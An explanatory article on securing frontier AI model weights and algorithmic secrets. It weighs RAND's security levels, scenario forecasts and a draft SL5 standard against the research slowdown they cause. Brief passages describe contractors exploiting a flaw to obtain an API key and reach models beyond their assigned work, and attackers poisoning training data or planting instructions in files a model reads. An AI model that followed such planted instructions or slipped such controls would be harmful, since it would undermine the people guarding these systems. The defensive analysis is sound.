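# Does Securing AI Model Weights Slow Research Too Much to Mandate?

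## What is weight security, and what do the highest levels mean?

Weight security is the branch of information security that protects a trained AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. The field's usual tools, such as access controls, encryption and guarded data centres, offer considerable protection against ordinary attackers. A foreign state willing to spend years and large sums to get a model is harder to stop, and a company that wants to do so has to change how its own researchers work. Governments, companies and outside analysts disagree about whether companies should be required to make those changes.

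### What a thief gets

A large language model is a long chain of arithmetic. Software turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them in a fixed order, and ends with a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). The fixed order is the model's architecture, and the weights are the numbers the software multiplies by. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts well. Whatever the model has learned about chemistry or programming is stored in their final values. The company saves those values as a file, which takes up terabytes for a frontier model (one at the limit of current ability).

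In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in California, explained why this file matters more than most of a lab's other property. The file holds the result of every expensive step in making the model. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and anyone reproducing either model from scratch would also have needed the data and the methods. A thief with the file needs only the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and computers to run the model. RAND estimated that running it would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, so $1,000 would have paid for roughly 150 million words. The thief can also run the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring, and no company can recall a copied file. By 2024, RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which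 one of the best models of its time had leaked permanently. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral.

The defender has some advantages too. A file of several terabytes is slow to move and easy to notice on a network. Most staff who use a model never need to read the file itself, so a company can keep the weights on a few servers and let them send requests through a restricted interface.

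Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for building a model, offer no such advantages. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier framework to cover these secrets. A secret may be a few lines of pseudocode or a trick for cleaning training data. It can be found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and many engineers need it to do their jobs. Experts at the RAND workshop behind the report pointed out that some of the field's most valuable ideas could leak through a casual conversation at a party.

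The thief also gains something different. Stolen weights give them one working model, ready to run, while a stolen method is something they can apply to every later model, if they have the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Someone who stole it before publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have made each of their own models much more useful. The two kinds of theft overlap a little, since weights reveal some of the methods used to make them.

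A company can reasonably protect weights and secrets to different degrees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting secrets to interfere more with productivity, because it means restricting ordinary talk and paperwork. A figure for "the cost of security" therefore means little unless the reader knows which of the two it covers. Someone can also copy some of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. This may require no more than a customer's access.

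### Five levels, five attackers

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, and defined a security level to match each class.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Duration | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
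| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an employee with access | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100, across several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

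The budgets understate what a state can do because they count only spending on the one operation. An intelligence agency already has infrastructure built for other purposes, a stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about, and legal cover, so it can do much more with ten million dollars than a criminal gang can. In the SL3 row, RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates because defending against them takes a similar level of investment. An insider has far less money and skill than a syndicate but may already hold a senior research post.

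The attacks that SL5 is meant to stop involve ten times as many people as those for SL4, and a hundred times the budget. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful of the SL5 type. Whether a lab needs SL5 therefore depends on whether some state would make that lab's model one of its few highest priorities. Even SL5 doesn't guarantee protection. RAND defined an SL4 system as one that "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, but an SL5 system only as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority ones.

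RAND listed minimum security measures for each level. The minimum number of independent security layers is two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5 the weights are also air-gapped, meaning no network connects them to the outside world. RAND made an exception for the copies that serve customers, which have to be reachable, and thought that protecting those to the same standard would take further research and specialised hardware.

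RAND concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that the full set of measures would probably require help from the national security community. It did not think that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a first draft from a nonprofit task force, lists as an open question whether private companies can vet their staff well enough alone or need government help through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers.

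RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. On SL4 and SL5, their views ranged from thinking that SL3 measures would already stop every attacker to thinking that nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They disagreed most about the measures likely to do substantial harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses about what would be enough, and the guesses are least certain for those measures.

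### Where the leading labs stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside assessment from 2026, places frontier AI companies at roughly SL3, which is good enough to disrupt criminal syndicates and insiders but too weak against nation-states. The estimate is for the companies as a group, and they could differ widely.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published documents that broadly fit that estimate. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, commits the company to maintaining or improving a set of protections called ASL-3. ASL (AI Safety Level) is Anthropic's own scale, and ASL-3 is not equivalent to RAND's SL3. According to the policy's public version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company amended the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from the threats it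 covers. RAND's SL3 requires protection against a disloyal senior researcher, so a company could meet ASL-3 as written and still fall short of SL3 on insider threats.

Anthropic (2026) wrote in its May 2026 safety roadmap that the strongest attackers might target the company "at some point in the future". It described a group of "moonshot" research projects on unconventional defences to find out how to stop such attackers, but did not claim that it could already stop them.

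Anthropic's policy also recommends a standard for the whole industry once AI can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams. Anthropic argues that developers should then be able to show that stolen weights would not make even users backed by top-tier states much more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to take security roughly at SL4. Thiergart and colleagues describe almost the same situation, a lab approaching fully automated AI research, as the primary use case for SL5. The difference matters because SL4, as RAND defines it, does not protect against states' top-priority operations, and a model that can do AI research by itself is likely to be a top-priority target. Anthropic's recommendation could still require a different level, since it depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible safety regime.

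An AI company can have a security failure that doesn't involve its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach several Anthropic models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of them. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights. The contractors could query the model only while the key worked, whereas someone who stole the weights could have run it indefinitely. The case reflects poorly on Anthropic's control of its vendors but is weak evidence of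 how well it stores the weights.

### Voluntary measures, contracts and laws

A company that protects its weights voluntarily can stop when it chooses. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security as a shared component of twelve companies' safety policies, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but such policies change. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends to everyone. SL4 is among the recommendations, which Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Anthropic's summaries of the three revisions from April and May 2026 mention no change on this point.

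The reason it gave was a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to build protections while others carry on, the least protected developers set the pace. An earlier analysis from outside the companies, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, reached a similar view. It argued that real assurance would take SL5, but that even a safety-minded company should not adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful rivals would be pressuring it to move quickly. If that is right, voluntary action will stall below the level that the companies themselves think the technology will need. That strengthens the case for a rule that binds all of them, although the rule would apply only in the country that made it.

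A security mandate is a binding government requirement to protect weights or secrets. It can be a condition in a contract, which binds the company that signs. For instance, a defence ministry might buy only from labs that hold their weights at SL4, and a lab that did not want the business could ignore the condition. A mandate can also be a law or regulation, which binds every developer that meets its criteria, including those that do not seek government contracts.

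Laws can also mention weights without requiring much protection for them. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) classed the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident". A legislature could use that definition to require a report after a theft, but the definition alone does not require developers to reach a given security level beforehand. IFP, a Washington think tank, has recommended some of the groundwork for a stricter rule. It wants the US defence department, the intelligence agencies and the government's AI standards centre to agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. Such guidelines become binding only when a contract or statute refers to them.

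Strong security slows the research of the company that adopts it, and the company's rivals, at home or in China, may not slow down. But a capable state may steal whatever the company leaves unprotected, and the company could then lose the lead that faster research was supposed to give it.

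## What do AGI scenarios say about security and research speed?

No company has yet run a frontier lab at SL5, so some of the most detailed thinking about the tradeoff between security and research speed comes from scenarios. These are dated, step-by-step accounts of how companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Anyone who writes one has to decide when the lab tightens its security, how much that slows research, and whether the lab does it in time.

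### A lab that puts speed first

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its main Chinese rival, DeepCent. In early 2026, OpenBrain's own AI makes its algorithmic progress 50% faster. The company's security is at SL2. A thief who stole the weights of its best model, Agent-1, could speed up their own research by nearly as much.

OpenBrain has a capable security team, about 5% of its staff, but according to a footnote the team is "mostly blocked" from introducing policies that could slow research. The footnote doesn't specify the policies or how much time blocking them saves. Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario, gives a motive for blocking them. Dean assumed that about 1,000 people at a leading lab handled the weights in their daily work, and that the lab gained more from this broad access than from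 restricting it. There was also less worth stealing because free Chinese models were close behind the best American ones.

By mid-2026 OpenBrain has reached SL3. China's intelligence agencies believe they can still steal the weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They have to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model that they may be unable to steal.

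The better model, Agent-2, arrives in January 2027 and triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. OpenBrain shows it to the US government in February. Some officials suggest nationalising the company, but the President's advisers from the tech industry warn that this would destroy what makes it valuable. The President only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's existing contract with the defence department, and China steals the weights before the new terms can make a difference. The advisers object to nationalisation, which is a much bigger step than a security rule, but their argument still leads the government to choose the mildest option.

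### What security costs after the theft

The White House then adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. Closing every fast connection out of the data centres would be the simplest robust fix, but OpenBrain can't do that because several data centres train the model together and have to exchange weights quickly. It closes most external connections and keeps the training links, with closer monitoring and an extra layer of encryption.

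Kokotajlo and colleagues judge that this fix has "a relatively low penalty to progress". The next model, Agent-3, is a file of about ten terabytes, and stealing it the way the first model was stolen would now take more than three months. The fix would not reliably stop the kind of top-priority operation that SL5 is meant to withstand, although US intelligence agencies expect they would have advance warning of one.

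If the fix slows research that little, OpenBrain could presumably have put much of it in place before the theft, so in this scenario speed was a poor reason to wait. The fix also depends on the file staying large. At a rate that moves ten terabytes in three months, stealing a one-terabyte copy would take about nine days, so smaller models or better compression would weaken the fix considerably.

Protecting algorithmic secrets is harder on the staff. By May 2027 the contract requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. The company sidelines or fires some non-Americans, people with suspect political views, and AI safety sympathisers who might become whistleblowers. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the loss of staff "only somewhat costly" because AI already does so much of the research. By then OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which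 they equate to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed.

That judgement would not hold for a lab whose people still do most of the research. It also covers only research speed, so it leaves out what a company loses by dismissing the employees most likely to raise an alarm about its models. In the scenario, the clearances only partly work. One spy keeps passing secrets to Beijing until August, when the government wiretaps employees and finds the leak.

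In this sequence, Kokotajlo and colleagues judge that throttling the training links would slow research too much, closing external connections slows it a little, and losing uncleared staff falls somewhere in between. They don't give a percentage for any of these slowdowns.

### What China gets from the weights

DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain before the theft and two months behind by August 2027. It is running the stolen model, Agent-2, which within a month or so of the theft has helped its engineers fix many of the software problems that kept their mix of chips from working efficiently.

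Yet DeepCent moves at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks computing power. China has 10% of the world's AI computing power, OpenBrain alone has 20%, and American companies together have 70%. AI multiplies the speed of Chinese research by 10 and of American research by 25. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the gap to widen again if China has to train its next models itself. A two-month gap also represents more progress when the leader is moving that fast.

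DeepCent works under stricter security than OpenBrain for much of this period. China has gathered its researchers and many of its chips at one site, cut the site's external connections and split staff into separate groups, mostly because it fears American sabotage. Dean expected China to reach SL5 for weights a few months before the United States. The scenario attributes DeepCent's slow pace mainly to chips, which suggests a judgment that security slowed it much less, though the effect of security may not have been estimated.

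### The numbers in the security forecast

Dean split RAND's levels into one scale for weights and another for secrets, and added a time limit. To reach a given level for weights, a lab must have a 95% chance of holding off the matching attacker for two months. The time limit makes sense if models improve so fast that an old one soon loses its value. For secrets, the lab must keep the attacker from getting more than one kilobyte of the ten most important it produced in the past month.

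A thief needs to move about two terabytes to steal the weights in Dean's example, but only one kilobyte to steal a useful secret. That is a ratio of about two billion, though Dean put it at around a million.

Dean estimated that a lab would need about 12 months to raise the security of its weights from SL3 to SL5. The estimate assumes that the government makes this a top priority, partly because of the theft, and that AI has by then become superhuman at cybersecurity. Secrets take longer and reach SL5 only in 2028.

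For these guesses, Dean drew on anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. Respondents strongly agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030 and that companies would probably need government help to reach SL5. They agreed somewhat less that reaching it would take more than six months and the highest level of government priority. There was some support for the idea that even 200 heavily vetted employees could include a spy. The polls did not cover how much research would slow down. The 12 months is also only the time it takes to install the protections, which doesn't determine how much they would slow research during or after installation.

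The forecast does show how much the research slowdown from security depends on automation. Dean expected about 2,000 employees to have broad access to the most valuable secrets through 2026. He started from a betrayal rate of 0.5%, roughly the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's thousand most important staff, and let it peak at 1%, or 20 of the 2,000 employees. In 2027 the lab cuts the group to 200 and then to about 100, which it can do only because AI has taken over much of the work. Dean thought even the group of 200 would likely include at least one spy or coerced employee, which would make SL5 for secrets almost unattainable.

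### Aschenbrenner's case for accepting the slowdown

In a 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that labs should adopt security measures far beyond their practice at the time: air-gapped data centres, research done only in rooms built for classified work, intensive vetting, and sign-off from several people before anyone could run code. He gave three arguments against the objection that these measures would slow American labs too much.

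He began with the difference between a lab's interest and the country's. A security measure that slows research by 10% could hurt a lab that adopts it alone. If every American lab adopts it, none loses ground to the others, and the country keeps its secrets. Anthropic later gave this collective action problem as its reason for not committing to SL4 on its own. The argument supports a mandate more directly than anything in *AI 2027*, but it leaves out Chinese labs.

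His second argument is that American labs were well ahead in algorithms, and that progress at 90% of full speed that stays in the country is worth more than progress at full speed that China steals at once. This is hard to dispute as stated, but it compares complete protection with complete and immediate theft, while real security would stop some thefts and miss others. A lead also depends on the difference between two speeds, so slowing research by 10% can shrink the lead by more than 10%.

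Finally, Aschenbrenner expected the government to demand a security crackdown by the time superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was close, if not sooner. A lab that then had to adopt extreme measures all at once would lose much more time than one that had tightened its security gradually.

Aschenbrenner offered the 10% as an illustration. He did not derive it from his list of measures, which might slow research by more. He was more definite about the value of stolen algorithmic secrets, which he thought could help China as much as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. By comparison, he thought US export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold. He therefore considered it more urgent to protect secrets than weights.

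*AI 2027* only partly fits this argument. Aschenbrenner feared that the American lead would vanish if China stole a model able to automate AI research. In *AI 2027*, China steals a model that can do much of that research but falls behind again because it lacks chips. Aschenbrenner doubted that chips would hold China back, because he thought it might well build power plants and data centres faster than the United States could. If he is right, theft would do more damage than it does in the scenario.

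Even a lead that survives may be too short to be useful. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of one to two years to give developers time to make superintelligence safe, and thought one or two months would leave no room for caution. By that standard, OpenBrain's two-month lead in August 2027 is far too short.

The two accounts also differ on timing. Aschenbrenner argues that security slows research most when it is added late. In *AI 2027*, the clearances come late but slow research little, because AI is doing the work of the people who leave. Both could be right about different security measures. Automation makes losing staff less disruptive, but it doesn't let a lab rebuild its data centres quickly, and a lab that waits for automation leaves its most valuable model exposed in the meantime.

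### A later scenario that publishes the secrets

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026 by largely the same team as *AI 2027*, proposes a way around the part of the problem that slows research most. It describes a deal in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. Companies make their AI research public so that outsiders can see what they are doing and dozens of companies around the world can catch up. Kokotajlo told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights".

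Under such a deal, a lab would not need clearances or separate research groups to protect its algorithms. It would still have to guard the large file containing its model weights, but RAND's work suggests this is less disruptive than protecting algorithms. The plan works only if both countries comply. If an American lab published its methods without a deal, it would give China, with nothing in return, advances that Aschenbrenner estimated to be equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power.

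In this scenario, the governments also deliberately delay superintelligence until 2040. AI Futures Project says it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Both sides want this ten-year delay, so a slowdown of 10% or even 30% from security hardly matters by comparison. The group recommends the deal but does not expect it to happen.

### Forecast, illustration and changing dates

In the web edition of *AI 2027* (2025), the AI Futures Project wrote that it aimed for accuracy while depicting one of many possible futures. It considered the scenario much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterward, and thought that the developments of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. The theft and everything after it fall in the less grounded period. The early footnote about blocked security staff falls in the better grounded one, but the forecast for that period is based on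 trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores, which are weak evidence of who wins arguments inside a company.

The scenario includes some details only to make the story concrete. Kokotajlo and colleagues were "not at all confident" that a defence contract was the most likely way for the government to work with a lab. The scenario is therefore poor evidence that security rules would arrive by contract or just too late.

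The group has revised its dates several times, in both directions. When it published the scenario, 2027 was its most likely year for AGI, though its median estimates were somewhat later. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates only slightly in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

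The latest revision, in November, was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. At that point a company would prefer a staff of only AI researchers to the best human team working without AI. They revised their forecasts mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. On that measure, Anthropic had already passed the stage at which the fictional theft takes place.

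They added that if a company trains such a model soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and maybe the weights. By Dean's 12-month estimate, a lab starting from SL3 would not have reached SL5 for its weights until the end of 2027, even if the US government had launched a top-priority programme in December 2026. Dean also assumed help from AI that was already superhuman at security work.

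## Which security measures would slow researchers, and how?

The SL5 Task Force wrote the draft SL5 standard of March 2026 with help from security staff at frontier labs. The draft is detailed enough to show which parts of a researcher's work would take longer, but it does not estimate the delays, so readers have to infer them from the rules. Thiergart and colleagues limited this version, 0.1, to measures that take years to prepare, and the full standard would add most of the controls found in existing high-security standards.

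The draft divides a lab's computers into two protected areas. The larger is the air-gapped SL5 Network, where researchers write code, run experiments and use internal AI models. It contains weight enclaves, isolated groups of machines that hold the weights of "covered models", which the lab has decided need SL5 protection. Enclaves are only for work that needs direct access to those weights, including training a model, running it, and mechanistic interpretability, which is research into how a model works internally. Every machine and terminal on the SL5 Network must be in a Red Zone, a secure room or building based on US government rules for handling intelligence secrets.

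| Control | One-time cost | Running cost | Cost in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped network | Separate network and terminals at every site | No web access, outside tools or work from home | Staff who will only work remotely |
| Weight enclaves | Isolated machines, chips with new security features | Waiting for tests and a signature on each version of the code | Engineers who review code |
| Outbound bandwidth limits | Hardware that caps the flow of data | Summaries in place of raw data, couriers for large transfers | Staff to handle the couriered drives |
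| Two-person rules | Approval systems | Waiting for the second person | Custodians and escorts taken from other work |
| Vetting in five tiers | Setting up a vetting programme | Repeat screening, reports on travel and foreign contacts | Staff who fail, refuse or cannot be assessed |
| Secure buildings | Shielded, windowless construction | Entry checks, no wireless devices or video calls | Staff who will not relocate or work in such a place |
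| Screening of incoming data | Separate holding systems and detection software | A delay for every dataset and piece of outside code | Reviewers for whatever the software flags |

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), closing labs' security gaps would take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and facilities. This investment slows research mainly by leaving less money for chips or by making labs wait for facilities to be built. The running costs and the loss of staff last as long as the rules apply.

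### The air gap and the weight enclaves

Researchers on the SL5 Network could not open a web page, install a package from the internet or query another company's AI model. They would have to look things up on a separate computer and pass anything they wanted to use through screening. They could not work from home, so if a training run failed at three in the morning, an engineer would have to travel to a Red Zone to fix it.

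The network can cover several sites joined by encrypted links, and Thiergart and colleagues mention San Francisco as a possible location for a remote office. Under the draft, frontier engineers could stay in the city if the lab built a Red Zone there. This removes one of the more serious objections to secure sites. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said it would be extremely hard to get these engineers to move to the desert to be near the machines.

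The SL5 Network has no publicly accessible parts, so a lab could not sell access to a covered model running on it. The lab would have to serve its customers with less sensitive models or keep another copy of the covered model under weaker protection.

The enclaves have stricter rules. Programmers often work interactively, typing a few lines, looking at the result and deciding what to type next. The draft bans interactive work inside an enclave, because anyone who can run arbitrary code next to the weights can look for a way to copy them. All code has to pass tests and receive a cryptographic signature, and the chips check the signature before running the code.

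Outside the enclaves, researchers can run less sensitive models, and they can run code that has not had a full human review as long as it stays in a confined environment with limited privileges. An experiment on a small model would therefore go ahead much as it does now. How much the enclaves slow a lab depends on how many of its experiments need a covered model.

The rule would probably slow interpretability researchers most. Their work needs the weights, and each question tends to depend on the previous answer. If testing and signing took a day (an illustrative figure), ten successive questions that now fill an afternoon would take two working weeks. Some of this research is meant to make models safer, so the rule would slow safety work too. A lab could shorten the wait by approving one flexible analysis tool and letting researchers change its settings, but that flexibility would also make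 the tool more useful to a thief.

New low-level code is another difficult case. An attacker might combine several approved, individually harmless operations to get data out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest one defence, which is to allow only bundles of operations that the lab has already checked for leaks. A researcher who invented a faster routine for the chips would then have to wait for someone to verify it.

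The chips may also cause delay. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely on the host computer's processor for some of the protection that, under the draft, the AI chip should control by itself. Manufacturers need years to design such features, and Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable chips will be available in time. A lab that had to wait for them, or use fewer chips, would lose computing power as well as researchers' time.

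### Bandwidth limits and training at several sites

An enclave has to send some data out for anyone to use the model. Under the draft, hardware would cap this flow so that even an undetected thief could not copy the weights quickly enough to be useful. Each lab would set its own cap. A cap of about 1.3 megabytes a second would let out ten terabytes in three months, roughly the rate in *AI 2027* after the theft.

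The cap allows around 300,000 tokens of plain text a second, far more than a thousand researchers could read. Shared among the scenario's 200,000 copies of Agent-3, that is only one and a half tokens a second each. The cap would hardly affect people who read a model's answers, but it could hold back automated research, the main use envisaged in the draft. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or sending out only a plan for an experiment, which a less capable model would carry out. Both would save bandwidth, but without the reasoning, staff outside the enclave would find it harder to check how the model reached its answer, and the less capable model might carry out the plan badly.

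Researchers studying the model's internal activity outside the enclave would reach the cap much sooner. If a model has 100 layers that each produce 10,000 two-byte numbers per token (again illustrative), the record for a single token is two megabytes, and the record for a page of text would use the enclave's entire allowance for about 18 minutes.

The cap slows research most when a lab trains one model at several sites. Training takes a very large number of small steps. In each step, groups of chips work through different examples, and each group calculates a gradient, which is a list of how far and in which direction to change each weight. The groups combine their gradients, make the same change to their copies of the weights, and begin the next step. A gradient has one number for every weight, so it is about as large as the weights. Chips in one building exchange gradients over very fast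 cables, and a lab that trains across several buildings needs fast links between them.

The draft requires each enclave to fit inside one facility and forbids any direct network connection between enclaves. A capped connection would be of little use anyway, because a cap that stretches copying the weights to three months also stretches exchanging a full gradient to about three months. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a case of drives.

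As an illustration, suppose the gradient is ten terabytes, drives copy data at two gigabytes a second, and the journey between sites takes four hours. Copying the gradient onto drives would take nearly an hour and a half, and loading it at the other end would take as long again. With security checks at both ends, a lab might manage one exchange a day. If a training step normally takes 30 seconds, each site would complete 2,880 steps between exchanges. By then the copies of the model would have diverged, because each had trained on different examples for a day. The usual method, which combines gradients at every step, cannot work with gaps that long.

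Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may make this kind of training infeasible. Their only suggestion, which they call speculative, is reinforcement learning with a daily exchange of gradients on physical media. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Each site can produce attempts on its own with day-old weights, so a long gap between exchanges may do less harm. The suggestion doesn't cover the earlier phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

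A lab could avoid the problem by keeping each large run at one site. If its chips were spread evenly over three sites, its largest run could use only a third of them, though the rest would be available for other experiments. A single site large enough for all the chips would remove that limit, but would take years to build.

The rule, which may be the most burdensome in the draft, might not survive into later versions. Thiergart and colleagues already allow ordinary traffic between sites to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, and they are asking for evidence on whether such devices could protect a fast long-distance link against attack by a state. If the devices could, labs might be able to keep training across sites.

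### Buildings, two-person rules and vetting

A Red Zone has continuous walls, floor and ceiling, soundproofing, and shielding against radio signals that could reveal what the computers are doing. It normally has no windows. People enter one at a time through a pair of interlocking doors. Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls are forbidden inside, so a researcher could not show a puzzling result to a colleague at another site over a video call. How much of this a lab needs depends on what it wants to protect. Thiergart and colleagues would apply one set of building rules to a lab worried only about theft of weights and encryption keys, and another to a lab also worried about sabotage or theft of algorithms.

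At least two authorised people must be in a Red Zone at all times, so nobody could stay late alone. The most sensitive operations on weights also need approval from two people, one of whom must be a custodian from the highest of the five vetting tiers. Researchers' wait for approval would depend mainly on how many custodians were on duty.

Anyone below the top tier, including people in the fourth, needs a continuous escort in a Red Zone. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft, which describes the top tier as being for custodians of the weights, presumably a small group. Every terminal on the SL5 Network is in a Red Zone, so the rule, taken literally, would make a lab put most of its research staff through top-tier vetting or pay many people to escort them all day. A later version could relax the rule for rooms that contain only terminals.

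The screening tiers are a private substitute for government security clearances. Everyone completes a long disclosure form modelled on the government's, and the top two tiers add interviews with the employee and their referees. The lab repeats the screening every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest. From the third tier up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. The fourth tier also requires them to give notice of travel, and the fifth also restricts what they can do after they leave the company. New employees may get provisional access, with extra safeguards, while the checks are under way.

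Thiergart and colleagues designed a private system partly because the government's would be hard to use. In a 2025 talk, Thiergart said that US clearances were too slow for the industry and that a very high share of technical staff, some of them irreplaceable, were not US citizens. This was her impression from dealing with the companies. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a firmer figure from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, which found that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. That figure overstates how many a citizenship requirement would exclude, since it includes naturalised citizens and Americans with foreign degrees. The draft does not exclude foreigners, but it does not specify what screening would count as equivalent for them.

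A security mandate that admitted only citizens would deprive a lab of its foreign employees' help for as long as it applied. An export control, unrelated to vetting, had a similar effect at Anthropic in June 2026. The US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the restriction 18 days later.

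State law may also make it harder for labs to vet candidates. As Just Security explains, a California employer that hires an outside investigator must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates should not see a counterintelligence assessment of themselves. Government help with vetting could avoid this problem, since the government could keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation. A June 2026 presidential memorandum lists such help among the assistance that agencies may offer AI companies.

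### Screening everything that comes in

The draft also restricts what enters the SL5 Network. An attacker could plant examples in public data that teach a model to misbehave, or hide instructions in a file that a model will later read. New material therefore stays in a physically separate holding area until software has screened it. The rule covers anything an AI model might take as input, including datasets, code, configuration files, images and prompts, so it applies to nearly everything brought into the network at a lab where AI helps with most tasks.

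A person has to review anything the software flags or cannot decide on. If a training set had a billion documents and the software flagged one in a thousand, people would have to review a million documents. The draft lets a lab check a sample large enough to show whether the detection works, which makes the task manageable but leaves some decisions to software. It also describes even the best detection available as inadequate against sophisticated attackers. A lab would therefore accept the delay for only partial protection, and would have to fund research to improve it.

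### One experiment under both systems

A researcher might think a frontier model would learn mathematics faster if its training examples came in a different order. They might want to test this on a saved copy of a half-trained model, using a public set of problems.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes the security of a representative frontier lab today. The lab limits how much data employees' devices can send out, allows only approved programs on them, and requires more than one person to grant access to especially sensitive assets. The lab does not try to stop states or sophisticated insiders. There, the researcher downloads the problems in a few minutes and spends a day writing the change and trying it on a small model. A colleague approves access to the half-trained model the next morning. The code fails three times on the larger model, as new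 code often does, but the researcher can see each error and fix it immediately. The experiment then runs overnight.

Now suppose the lab follows the draft standard. The researcher already has top-tier vetting, and a second person is in the room. The problem set goes through screening first. The day of work on the small model is unchanged because it happens outside the enclave. The half-trained model is in the enclave, so the code must be tested and signed. When the code fails, the researcher gets an error report, fixes it outside, and resubmits it.

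| Step (all durations illustrative, in eight-hour working days) | Lab today | Draft standard |
|---|---|---|
| Bring in the problem set | 10 minutes | 2 hours |
| Write the change and try it on a small model | 1 day | 1 day |
| Get approval to use the half-trained model | 1 hour | Half a day |
| Test and sign the first version and three corrections | Not required | 4 days |
| Correct the three errors | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
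| Run the experiment | Overnight | Overnight |
| Total | About 1.3 days and a night | About 6 days and a night |

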